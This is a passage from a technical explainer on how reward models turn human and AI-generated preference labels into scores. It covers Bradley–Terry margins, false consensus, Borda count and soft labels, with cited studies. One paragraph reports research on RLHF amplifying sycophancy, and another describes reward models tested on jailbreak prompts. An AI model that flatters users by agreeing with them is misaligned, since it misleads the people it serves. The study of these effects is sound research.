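FOR's win rate reaches 50% when s, the synthetic share of the comparisons, is 0.10 / 0.58, or about 17%. A developer with 1,000 human comparisons of this pair would reverse the human majority by adding about 210 synthetic ones. With 9,000 synthetic comparisons, FOR wins 9,220 of the 10,000 and has a reward margin of 2.47, compared with −0.41 from the human labels alone.

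The more closely people are divided, the fewer synthetic comparisons it takes to reverse the majority's preference. If 75% of people preferred BOTH, the winner would flip once 34% of the data was synthetic, and if 90% did, it would flip at 45%. Both shares are modest compared with common practice. At the prices *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated, a developer who spent equally on human and synthetic comparisons would end up with about 92% synthetic ones.

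The 17% applies to the pair on its own, but a reward model usually trains on AGAINST as well. The human labels and the synthetic labels each fit the Bradley–Terry formula, but a mixture of them does not. With nine synthetic comparisons for every human one, the log-odds are 2.47 for FOR over BOTH and 2.79 for BOTH over AGAINST. Scores that matched these two values would put FOR ahead of AGAINST by 5.26, but the log-odds for that pair are only 2.94.

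The fit has to compromise among the three pairs. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, it must make each response's average win probability, taken over the responses it is compared with, equal its average label share. If the three pairs have equal numbers of comparisons, FOR ends up ahead of BOTH by 2.04 instead of 2.47, and it overtakes BOTH at 23% synthetic data instead of 17%. Overtaking BOTH takes more synthetic data because FOR's score now also depends on its comparisons with AGAINST, and people split evenly on that pair.

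A response's score can therefore differ a good deal from what any single win rate suggests. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that even when a labeler nearly always prefers a response that agrees with the user over one that does not, the agreeing responses can have lower fitted scores on average. This can happen because explaining rare losses can require score differences large enough to outweigh the many wins.

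Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, warn that adding a few human labels to many AI labels generally does not correct the AI's bias and may reinforce it. In their method, the simulated annotator also labels the pairs that people judged. The method measures how far the two sets of labels differ and subtracts the resulting error from the training loss. In the voting example, the annotator favors FOR 98% of the time, 58 points more often than people do. Subtracting those 58 points leaves 40%, and the margin returns to −0.41.

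The method performed nearly as well as training on human labels alone in tests on sentiment, summarization and short dialogues. It would work less well on a contested question. The correction is only as precise as the human sample, and an annotator that gives nearly the same answer every time adds almost no information about which people will disagree. With 1,000 human comparisons, the corrected share has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, no better than counting the 1,000 human votes directly.

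### Whether trained models follow the formula

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how margins respond to corrupted labels. Wu used a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen between two assistant responses, with 160,800 pairs for training and 8,552 for testing. Wu randomly swapped the winner and loser in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training pairs, then trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion.

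The average margin shrank steadily as more labels were swapped, as the formula predicts, because swapping moves every label share toward 50%. It fell to half its original size at about 16% swapped labels for the small model and 33% for the large one. If a model fit the label shares exactly, every margin would be at most half its original size by the time a quarter of the labels were swapped. The small model meets this condition but the large one does not, so the log-odds predict the direction of the change well but its size only roughly. Wu trained each model on a single pass through the data, which may partly explain the mismatch.

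Accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, barely reflected the damage at first, dropping 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels swapped. It measures how often the model gives the higher score to the response that people chose, so it depends only on the sign of each margin, not the size. Wu's swaps were random and made the labels more mixed, whereas a simulated annotator makes them more uniform. If accuracy is also insensitive to that change, a developer could considerably inflate the margins on pairs that divide people without noticing a change in accuracy.

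### False consensus from human labels

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct measurement of margins on divided pairs, using MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets from their study of model judges. Annotators were divided on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, and strongly divided on 11% and 15%.

They trained separate reward models for each dataset, starting from Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and measured the margins on 500 unseen pairs. One version learned from a single majority-vote label per pair, and another learned from each annotator's label separately. In theory, the second should have small margins on pairs that divided the annotators, because some labels favor one response and some the other.

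Zhang and colleagues also trained a different kind of model on HelpSteer2, whose annotators had rated each response from 1 to 5. This model predicts the rating directly by minimizing squared error, so the gap between two predicted ratings serves as its margin. Trained on majority labels, it gave these average gaps:

| How people judged the pair | Average gap in predicted rating | Relative to agreed pairs |
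|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 1.57 | 100% |
| Agreed on a tie | 0.86 | 55% |
| Divided | 1.22 | 78% |
| Strongly divided | 1.34 | 85% |

The reward gap on pairs that divided people was about halfway between the gaps on pairs they agreed were tied and pairs where they agreed on a winner. Among the divided pairs, the gap was larger where people disagreed more strongly, whereas a score meant to reflect shared opinion should give a smaller gap there.

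For the Bradley–Terry models, Zhang and colleagues report the average probability that the model assigns to the response it scores higher. These models, too, favored one response about as heavily on divided pairs as on agreed ones, even after training on every annotator's label. Using every label did lower the probabilities in general. On MultiPref, the average fell from 79% with majority labels to 67% on pairs with an agreed winner, and from 66% to 58% on agreed ties. On HelpSteer2, the corresponding changes were from 75% to 72% and from 67% to 63%. But because the margins shrank on all kinds of pairs, the smaller margins don't help distinguish divided pairs from agreed ones.

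This probably happens because one network is shared across prompts. The test pairs were new, so a model could give a divided pair a small margin only by recognizing from the text that people would disagree about it. Training with a single score does little to teach the network this, which is why Zhang and colleagues went on to build models that predict a distribution of scores.

Larger models from other developers were no less confident. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a Bradley–Terry model that ranked among the best at the time, gave its preferred response an average probability of 84% on MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed on a winner. On pairs where most annotators saw a tie, the average was still 76%.

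The agreed and divided groups in this experiment are partly mixed, because each pair had only three to five annotators. If a population is split 60 to 40 on a pair and nobody calls it a tie, four annotators will still be unanimous about 16% of the time, and the pair will count as agreed. If the split is 90 to 10, at least one of the four will dissent about 34% of the time, and the pair may count as divided although it should have a margin of 2.20. Some of the similarity between the two groups' margins must come from this mixing. It is less likely to explain the result for strongly divided pairs, since a stray dissenter would rarely express a significant preference.

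There is also evidence that the disagreement is real. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), which analyzes the same two datasets, reports that the annotators' ratings often form clusters or opposite poles. Careless marking alone would mostly scatter the ratings a little around one value.

All these labels came from people, so false consensus does not require a simulated annotator. Majority voting alone can produce it, for example when people are split 60 to 40 between BOTH and FOR and the developers record only the majority's choice among a group of randomly chosen annotators.

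| Annotators per pair | Chance that the recorded label is BOTH | Reward margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.77 |
| 101 | 98% | 3.8 |

With 101 annotators per pair, the margin is almost as large as the one from the simulated annotator, although it points in the direction most people favor. Asking more people is the usual way to improve a label, but it makes this margin a less accurate measure of agreement. Halpern and colleagues observe that many prominent projects deliberately reduce the votes to a majority label and discard the rest as noise.

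Simulation is a second cause, and the two can combine. A developer might draw three verdicts from the simulated annotator and keep the majority, hoping to remove random errors. If each draw is FOR with probability 0.98, the majority verdict is FOR 99.88% of the time, and FOR's reward margin over BOTH rises from 3.89 to 6.7.

### What a correlation with human ratings can show

Three to five annotators per pair are too few to estimate an agreement share well. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used many more in *Artificial Hivemind*. Their Infinity-Chat dataset contains about 26,000 real requests with no single right answer, such as "Write a metaphor about time". For 50 of these prompts, they had 25 people rate each of 15 responses and another 25 compare each of 10 pairs, for a total of 31,250 annotations. Annotators often disagreed, and the votes on some pairs were spread almost evenly across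 the options.

Jiang and colleagues then compared the human judgments with the scores of six highly ranked reward models, 56 language models and four model judges. They correlated each model's scores with the average human rating or, for pairs, the difference in the model's scores with the difference in human ratings. The correlations were substantially weaker on the items where people disagreed most and on responses that people rated as similar in quality. This held for both ratings and comparisons, and under other ways of choosing the disputed items.

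This shows that reward models track average human opinion less reliably where opinion is divided, but not that their margins are too large. Multiplying every margin by ten does not change the correlation, so margins of 0.41, 1.10 and 2.20 give the same correlation as margins of 4.1, 11 and 22. Jiang and colleagues also standardized the reward scores before comparing them, which removes the original scale.

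Some of the drop would occur even with a good reward model. On disputed pairs, the average human ratings of the two responses tend to be close, so there is little variation for the model's scores to track, and random error in the ratings and scores makes up more of what remains. Statisticians call this restriction of range. A better test would compare the probability each margin implies that a person prefers a given response with the fraction of the 25 people who preferred it.

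*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) compares implied probabilities with outcomes, but for questions with right answers. It uses RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a reward model must find the best of four responses. The paper converts each model's scores into the probability that each response is the best, then checks whether those probabilities match how often the model is right. Models with better calibration tended to have higher accuracy, but the relationship was imperfect, so the size of the scores provides some information beyond accuracy. The link was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions.

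Each benchmark item has one response labeled correct, so a model can be well calibrated on the benchmark by being nearly certain about every item and nearly always right. That skill doesn't help on a contested question, where a well-calibrated margin should be close to zero. Thies and colleagues also excluded the benchmark's category of ties because their test requires a single best response.

### Human and synthetic labels for the same pairs

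No published study appears to have trained one reward model on human labels and another on synthetic labels for the same pairs, then compared their margins. The argument that simulated annotators inflate margins therefore combines separate results. The formula turns one-sided labels into large margins, Wu's experiment confirms that margins grow and shrink with the label share, and model judges on MultiPref named a winner as often when human annotators disagreed as when they agreed. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also warns that an overconfident AI judge can distort the training objective, but it describes this as a general risk without measuring it.

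The missing experiment would not be difficult. MultiPref has four human verdicts on each of 10,000 pairs, and a model judge could label the same pairs cheaply. The 500 Infinity-Chat pairs, with 25 votes each, could serve as the test set. For a pair with a true split of 60 to 40, the log-odds from 25 votes have a standard error of about 0.41, which is too large to judge one pair but adequate for an average over hundreds.

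Two reward models trained on the same pairs may still end up with similar margins on divided questions, contrary to the prediction, if both fail to identify which questions divide people, as the models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment did. Synthetic labels would then add little false consensus beyond what majority voting already causes. For a pair that people split 60–40 and the judge decides the same way 98% of the time, the formula predicts a margin of 0.41 from human labels and 3.89 from the judge's, so even a modest experiment should be enough to distinguish the two outcomes.

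## Hidden context: what a single score does with divided opinion

A reward model receives a prompt and a response, but no information about the person who judged them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a comparison but does not reach the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity and passing mistakes, the date of the judgment, and the instructions the annotator was following.

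They write the value of response A as u(A, z), where z stands for the hidden context. Someone with context z picks whichever response has the higher value, and picks at random if the values are equal. The training data mix comparisons made under many values of z without recording which was which, so the reward model learns from an average:

p(A beats B) = share of z with u(A, z) > u(B, z), plus half the share with u(A, z) = u(B, z)

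When z is the identity of a randomly chosen person, p is the agreement share.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers, most of whom have high incomes, whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Most prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but low-income students lose information they need to work out how to afford college.

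Suppose that 80% of customers have high incomes and lose 1 point by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 points (the point values are invented). Including the information is worth 1.2 points per customer on average, but only 20% of the comparisons favor it, so its reward margin is −1.39. The margin would be the same if the information were useless to everyone and 20% of customers had picked it by mistake.

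### Why Bradley–Terry scores follow Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry fit combines the hidden contexts by a voting rule called Borda count. A response's Borda count is its average probability of beating the available responses, with its comparison against itself counted as one half. The fitted scores rank the responses in the same order as their Borda counts do.

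Halpern and colleagues give a short proof in their survey. It starts from the condition that also determined the scores for mixed labels: each response's average implied win probability must equal its average label share. For response A, this means

Σ P(A beats C) = Σ p(A beats C)

Both sums run over the other responses C. P is the probability implied by the fitted scores, and p is the win rate in the data. Adding one half to each side, for A against itself, makes the right side equal to A's Borda count times the number of responses. The left side becomes f(r(A)), where f(t) is the sum of 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − r(C)))) over all responses, including A. Because f is the same for every response and always increases with t, a response with a higher Borda count must also have a higher score.

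In the compulsory-voting example, people prefer BOTH to each rival 60% of the time, so its Borda count is (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.567. FOR and AGAINST each get (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.467. BOTH has the highest Borda count, although only 20% of people rank it first. The theorem also explains why FOR overtook BOTH once synthetic comparisons passed 23% of the data, the share at which their Borda counts are equal.

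The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Adding a ridge penalty does not change how the responses rank. If developers sample some responses more often than others, the Borda count becomes a weighted average in which beating a common response counts for more. The result can fail if the choice of one response in a pair depends on the other. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that Borda count is not defined in that case, and they see no obvious way to extend the equivalence. A neural network that shares what it learns across prompts breaks the assumption that each response can get any score, so in practice the theorem describes a tendency.

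### When the ranking matches average value

A developer might instead want to rank responses by their average value to people, which would put the Pell Grant information first. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which the Bradley–Terry ranking matches this one. Each person's value for a response is the average value plus a personal deviation. The two rankings agree if the deviations are independent across responses, follow the same distribution for every response, and can differ from each other by small amounts.

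This condition is reasonable for careless marking, but a contested question is unlikely to meet it. Someone who likes FOR more than the average person does will usually like AGAINST less, so their deviations from the average on the two answers are not independent. People's views of BOTH probably also vary less than their views of either one-sided answer. The rankings may still agree when the condition fails, but they are not guaranteed to.

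Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case in which they disagree even though the majority is right about every pair:

| Response | Value to people | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60%, 0 for 40% | 6 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

A beats each of the others 60% of the time, and its average value is more than twice B's. But B beats C 90% of the time, which gives B a higher Borda count than A, so the reward model ranks B first.

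No method of analyzing the comparisons can always identify which response is better on average. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everyone, while B is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half. B's average value is 1, so B is better. If B is instead worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, its average is −1, and A is better. People split 50–50 between A and B in both cases, so a developer can't tell the cases apart by collecting more comparisons.

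Borda count ignores how strongly people feel because it depends only on how each person orders the responses. A low-income student's need for the grant information counts no more than a high-income student's mild preference for something else. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that ignoring strength of feeling can also be a safeguard, since a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues instead that the average reward over types of user is the natural goal for a single model serving a varied population. Standard methods do not maximize this average, and the paper's proposed approximation needs a second comparison from the same person for every comparison in the dataset.

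### Arguments for and against Borda count

The main argument for Borda count is that it favors responses with broad support. Halpern and colleagues describe its winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to, and say that Borda count ranks polarizing responses lower. BOTH fits this description, because nobody in the voting example ranks it last. BOTH is a sensible response to a question about compulsory voting for a chatbot that answers millions of people with different politics.

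There is also a practical argument for Borda count. A scoring rule gives a response points according to its place in each person's ranking, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count is, in effect, the only such rule that a developer can compute from pairwise win rates. Counting first choices, for example, requires knowing each person's favorite, which cannot be determined from separate comparisons.

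But for the same reason, an apparent compromise may not be one. Suppose half of a population ranks the responses FOR, BOTH, AGAINST and the other half ranks them in reverse. Every pair splits 50–50, and BOTH is everyone's second choice. Now suppose half ranks them BOTH, FOR, AGAINST and the other half ranks them in reverse. Every pair still splits 50–50, but half the population puts BOTH first and half puts it last. The win rates and Borda counts are the same in both cases, so a reward model can't distinguish a compromise from a response that divides people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences can produce the same pairwise shares.

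Borda count can also override a majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people choosing a color. Two rank red first, green second and blue last, while three rank blue first, red second and green last. Red gets 7 pairwise wins, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although three of the five people like blue best. Without green, blue would have beaten red 3 to 2.

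Even if nobody changes their mind, the result depends on which other responses people compare and how many versions of each response there are. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models tend to produce many near-copies of the same answer. If a model offers four wordings of the blue answer alongside one red and one green, and people don't care which wording they get, the extra wordings reverse the outcome, giving blue a Borda count of 0.53 and red 0.52.

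Annotators can also exploit the rule. If the three people who prefer blue falsely rank green above red, red's total falls to 4 and blue wins with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues cite this kind of incentive to misreport as a weakness of training on many people's comparisons, though an annotator would need some idea of how others vote to do this well.

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works well if it violates basic principles of voting. They prove that, under mild assumptions, it does follow pairwise majorities and choose a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. According to Dong and colleagues, the result assumes that one evaluator labels each comparison. Developers collect much of their data this way, but it weakens the guarantee because each recorded majority is just one person's choice. A model that follows these labels faithfully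 may still depart from what most people would have chosen.

### Alternatives to one winning score

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing Borda count with maximal lotteries. This rule gives each response a probability so that a response drawn from the lottery wins at least as often as it loses against one drawn from any other lottery. A response that beats every rival by majority gets probability 1, as BOTH does in the voting example and blue does in the color example. They also prove that Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy on pairwise preferences without first reducing them to scores, approximates this rule.

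Maximal lotteries is most useful when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose Ana ranks the colors red, blue, green, Bob ranks them green, red, blue, and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by 2 to 1. Borda count ties all three, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that randomness in training would probably give one of them a slightly higher score and push the model toward it. Maximal lotteries instead gives each color a probability of one third.

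But it does not help with a simple division of opinion. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, that response gets probability 1, just as it would if 98% preferred it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes making the policy's answers proportional to the population's preferences instead. If that meant matching first choices, the policy in the voting example would argue for compulsory voting 40% of the time, argue against it 40% of the time, and present both sides 20% of the time. That represents the population fairly across many conversations, but 80% of users would get a one-sided answer.

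*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) connects these disputes to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. With three or more options, the only rule for combining rankings that respects unanimous preferences, ignores irrelevant options and always produces a consistent ranking is one that copies a single person's ranking. Choosing a rule therefore means choosing which principle to give up. Maura-Rivero and colleagues reply that lotteries avoid much of the difficulty because they don't require a single fixed ranking.

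#### How much average value the rules can lose

Another way to compare the rules is by how much average value each could lose. Gölz and colleagues measure this with distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value a method delivers. They assume that each person assigns every response a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses according to a personal Bradley–Terry formula, where a constant k sets how reliably people choose what they value more. If someone picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99% of comparisons, k is about 4.6.

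Some loss is unavoidable if each person supplies only one comparison. Suppose 19% of people value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 81% value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.1. With k at 4.6, the first group almost always picks the special response and the second group mildly prefers the others, so every pair splits about 50–50. The special response has a higher average value than the others, 0.19 compared with 0.08, but no method can identify it from the comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that at this k no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.34.

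Nash learning achieves that limit. Borda count does worse, with a guarantee of about 5.5 at the same k, and at large k its worst case is at least about twice the limit. RLHF can do far worse when a KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting model. This can happen when most of the comparisons involve a response that the policy rarely gives. The reward model then fits those comparisons at the expense of the responses the policy has to choose between, and it may score a worse one above a better one.

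*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply presented at ICML 2026, defends RLHF on this point. It shows that RLHF can produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one when the responses people compare are drawn from the starting model's own output distribution. Otherwise some loss is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Developers who collect comparisons on their own model's responses are close to the favorable case, while those who reuse a dataset of other models' responses may not be. These results concern average usefulness, so they don't show that a reward margin measures how much people agree.

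#### Using context that the system can see

Some hidden context can be recovered, because chatbots with user accounts often have information about the person asking. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use this information to give different groups different answers. In their simplest example, half the users value only the first of two responses and the other half value only the second. Any fixed mixture of the responses has an average value of 0.5, but a policy that uses each user's type can reach 1.

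Their method learns one policy for many overlapping groups from a single comparison per person, and asymptotically gives every group the best guarantee that Gölz and colleagues found for a population as a whole. They tested it on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

Personalization suits coffee and the Pell Grant, where a student's income determines which answer is useful. It suits compulsory voting less well, because supporters and opponents would each get arguments for their own view. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* warns that personalization can create echo chambers and reinforce existing biases.

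### What changes when one model supplies the labels

The Borda counts in the voting example look very different if the comparisons come from the simulated annotator.

| Response | Borda count from people | Borda count from the simulated annotator |
|---|---|---|
| FOR | 0.467 | 0.83 |
| BOTH | 0.567 | 0.50 |
| AGAINST | 0.467 | 0.17 |

Changing the voting rule would not help. FOR beats each rival at least 98% of the time in the synthetic data, so maximal lotteries would give it probability 1.

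The theory suggests why, though this is a deduction and not an experimental result. When people make the comparisons, z changes from one label to the next. The reward model cannot see z, but 60% of the labels favor BOTH over FOR and 40% favor FOR, so the fit averages over the disagreement in the data. A simulated annotator that always answers from one implicit viewpoint keeps z fixed, so the formula for p averages over a population with only one member.

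The annotator's viewpoint may be a blend of many opinions in its training data, or one opinion that its training happened to favor. Either way, the averaging or selection happened before the annotator wrote any label, and the labels contain no trace of it. A population that prefers BOTH by 60 to 40 and a population that unanimously prefers FOR could lead to identical synthetic datasets. No change to the loss or the reward model could then show which population was real. Human comparisons already leave out how strongly people feel, and synthetic comparisons of this kind also leave out how many people are on each side.

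The annotator still picks BOTH over FOR 2% of the time. This variation formally counts as hidden context, but it comes from random sampling or the order of the responses, not from differences between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning as a remedy, but that method detects hidden context through inconsistent labels, so it would detect little here.

A fixed viewpoint is not always worse than a vote. A simulated annotator told to consider every student might prefer the answer that mentions the Pell Grant, although most of the company's customers would vote against it. It could weigh how much each group stands to gain, which a count of individual votes leaves out. But the labels would record only its conclusion, so they wouldn't show how it had weighed the groups.

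#### Putting the context back

Developers can also vary z deliberately by changing the simulated annotator's instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues did this with the public Anthropic dataset, where people had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The prompts in the two parts differed so much that a reward model could infer the standard from them. To hide the standard, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite one. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the original annotator, it agreed with the human label 63% of the time, a rate they describe as similar to that between researchers and annotators on the original data.

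They then trained reward models on each kind of label and on the mixture, and tested them on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of the prompts. The model trained only on harmlessness labels did so for 4%, but was no better than chance at judging which of two ordinary answers was more helpful. The model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher for 25%. Instructions can put disagreement into labels that come partly from one model, and a reward model trained on those labels will average it. But the researchers knew the two standards and gave them roughly equal weight. On a contested question, someone would have to decide which viewpoints to include and how many people hold each.

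Written principles are another form of context. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat each principle in a list like the one used in Constitutional AI as a voter. A response that is better by every principle can still fail to get the higher score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) showed this for rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features, although Borda count itself always respects unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it can also happen with more flexible models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of limited size.

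They explain that when the principles disagree on many pairs, large scores are penalized, so the fit mostly reflects the comparisons that are most frequent or involve the largest differences. It may then misrank a pair on which every principle agrees. For weighted-sum rewards, they prove that the model ranks such unanimous pairs correctly if the comparisons cover all kinds of difference evenly and the differences are all the same size. Developers could try to approximate these conditions by choosing which pairs to label, which is easier with a simulated annotator than with people.

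Using personas is the most direct way to try to restore the missing variation between people. If the simulated share within each group matched the human share, the overall win rates would equal the agreement shares, and BOTH would again have the highest Borda count. In the panels described earlier, the simulated shares were far from the human shares.

An accurate simulated panel would only reproduce human data, and fitting a single score to it would lose the same information. But the developer would know which persona gave each label and could easily save that information. A method like that of Brodkey and colleagues could then learn a separate answer for each group, though the simulator's estimates of each group's preferences would still need to be checked against real members of the group.

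## Soft labels: recording degrees of preference

A standard preference dataset records each comparison as a winner and a loser, so a pair that splits people 60 to 40 looks the same as one on which nearly everyone agrees. A soft label records the degree of preference as a number between 0 and 1. In the compulsory-voting example, the label for BOTH over FOR would be 0.6 if it came from people and 0.02 if it came from the simulated annotator. Either label produces a finite margin, but the margin is correct only when the label is 0.6.

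### How a soft label sets the margin

A soft label replaces the label share in the Bradley–Terry loss. If the label for A over B is q, the loss gives weight q to a verdict for A and weight 1 − q to a verdict for B. The fitted margin m is then the log-odds of q, where the implied win probability p(m) equals q. This margin is 0.41 for a label of 0.6 and 3.89 for a label of 0.98. A plain verdict is a label of 1, which no finite margin can fit exactly.

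One label of 0.6 therefore has the same effect on average as ten verdicts that split 6 to 4, so a developer who trains on every annotator's vote is in effect already using soft labels. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models this way, and the models still didn't distinguish pairs that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on. Even soft labels from people therefore don't guarantee accurate margins on new pairs.

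Soft labels reduce random error, because the average of ten people's verdicts varies less than one verdict. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) studies feedback on a scale with several levels instead of a plain choice. It proves that finer scales help a reward model learn, and in its experiments they improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

The proof assumes that the labels for a pair average out to the population's true preference probability, an assumption the paper calls the wisdom of the crowd. Verdicts from randomly chosen people meet this condition, but the simulated annotator's labels do not, however many a developer collects.

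Soft labels have support beyond reward modeling. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that a model that outputs a probability distribution should be trained on the distribution of human annotations, and that this match explains the better calibration others have observed. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which applies voting theory to the control of AI, describes two ways developers can get such labels. They can pool people's votes into shares or ask annotators to report probabilities directly.

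But a soft label doesn't show why people disagree. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the margin. A margin of 0.41 might come from a question that people argue about fiercely or from two answers that most people can barely tell apart.

### Early use of model probabilities as labels

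In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic took its harmlessness labels from a pretrained feedback model. The researchers showed the model each pair of responses with one of 16 written principles, and used the probabilities it gave to "(A)" and "(B)" as training targets. They made 182,831 comparisons this way and added 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. These soft labels gave much better results than labels of 0 and 1.

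The researchers suspected that the soft labels worked because they were fairly well calibrated. They had checked calibration on test questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that each had a designated better answer. That check shows how often the model picks the designated answer when it is 80% sure, but not whether 80% of people would agree with the model on a contested question.

The method stopped producing soft labels when the feedback model reasoned in writing first, because the reasoning usually named a winner and the probability of the final answer was then close to 0 or 1. Sampling several pieces of reasoning for each pair would have produced softer labels but required more computation. The researchers instead clamped the probabilities, raising those below a lower limit to that limit and reducing those above an upper limit to that one. Limits of 20% and 80% helped slightly,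 and limits of 40% and 60% helped more, so they used the narrower range for their main results. They judged qualitatively that models trained without clamping gave more extreme responses.

Almost every label started near 0 or 1, so clamping turned nearly all of them into 0.4 or 0.6. A label of 0.6 caps the margin at 0.41 however clear the choice was, compared with 1.39 for a label of 0.8. The human helpfulness comparisons kept their hard labels, so clamping probably also reduced the influence of harmlessness on the combined score. The better responses after clamping are therefore only weak evidence that 60% was closer to what people thought.

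Google's *RLAIF vs. RLHF* also took soft labels from a model, using the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2" and averaging them over both orders of the responses. The reward model trained directly on these averages. Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to a baseline model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a system trained on human labels. The difference was not statistically significant.

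But the study did not test the degrees of preference in the labels. To measure how well the labels matched human choices, the researchers rounded them, so that 0.6 and 0.99 both counted as a vote for the first response. For summaries, they also tested the labels only on examples where human annotators had been highly confident. A labeler could score perfectly and still give 0.99 to every pair that divided people.

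### What developers do now

The same Google study also used the labeling model's ratings directly as the reward. The model rates each response from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average rating, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those produced by training a reward model on verdicts from a labeler of the same size. The most advanced systems have since moved in a similar direction, toward model judges that score or rank answers during training.

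Agnihotri and Kapoor say the raw token probabilities of current judges are badly overconfident, which contrasts with Anthropic's experience in 2022. This may be because Anthropic's feedback model was only pretrained, while most judges today have been trained further. Agnihotri and Kapoor correct their own judge by multiplying its log-odds by one constant and adding another, both fitted on 1,024 answers to mathematics problems. During training, the corrected judge had about half the calibration error of a conventional judge built on the same base model (0.074 against 0.141).

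How well the correction worked depended on the kind of problem, though. On problems that the policy mostly failed, the corrected judge's average estimate of the chance of a correct answer was 28%, while the true rate was 17%. Preference labels allow even less correction. The order of two responses is arbitrary, so swapping them must turn 70% into 30%, which means the added constant must be zero. That leaves only temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds by the same number.

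Researchers who still train reward models on comparisons now have datasets with several human votes per pair, including MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. According to Fang and colleagues, standard methods still reduce split votes to a majority label. Their method trains on the fraction of annotators who preferred each response, the kind of soft label that the wisdom-of-the-crowd assumption describes.

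### How different losses use the number

Many developers skip the reward model and train the policy on comparisons with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO treats the change in the policy's own probabilities as a reward. If training has multiplied the odds of the policy writing A instead of B by some factor, the margin between A and B is β times the logarithm of that factor. The margin starts at zero, and with plain verdicts DPO keeps raising it without limit.

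Conservative DPO adds soft labels by summing two DPO losses, one with A as the winner, weighted by q, and one with B as the winner, weighted by 1 − q. This is the soft-label loss from above applied to the policy, so the margin stops at the log-odds of the label. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses an almost identical loss and shows that the update is zero when the predicted preference equals the label.

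Label smoothing applies one soft label to every pair. *GRAM* (2025), which trains a general-purpose reward model, writes it as

−log p(m) + εm

where m is the margin of the recorded winner and ε is a small constant. Rearranging the logarithms shows that this is exactly the soft-label loss with a label of 1 − ε for each winner. With ε at 0.1, the margin stops at 2.20, and with ε at 0.4 it stops at 0.41, the same as clamping a near-certain label to 60%. The paper reports that smoothing was critical to training its reward models. It prevents runaway margins, but it treats a split decision and a unanimous one alike.

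#### Geometric averaging

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes a different use of the label. Its method, geometric DPO, multiplies the margin inside the DPO loss by 2q − 1, where q is at least 0.5. The update to the policy then has size

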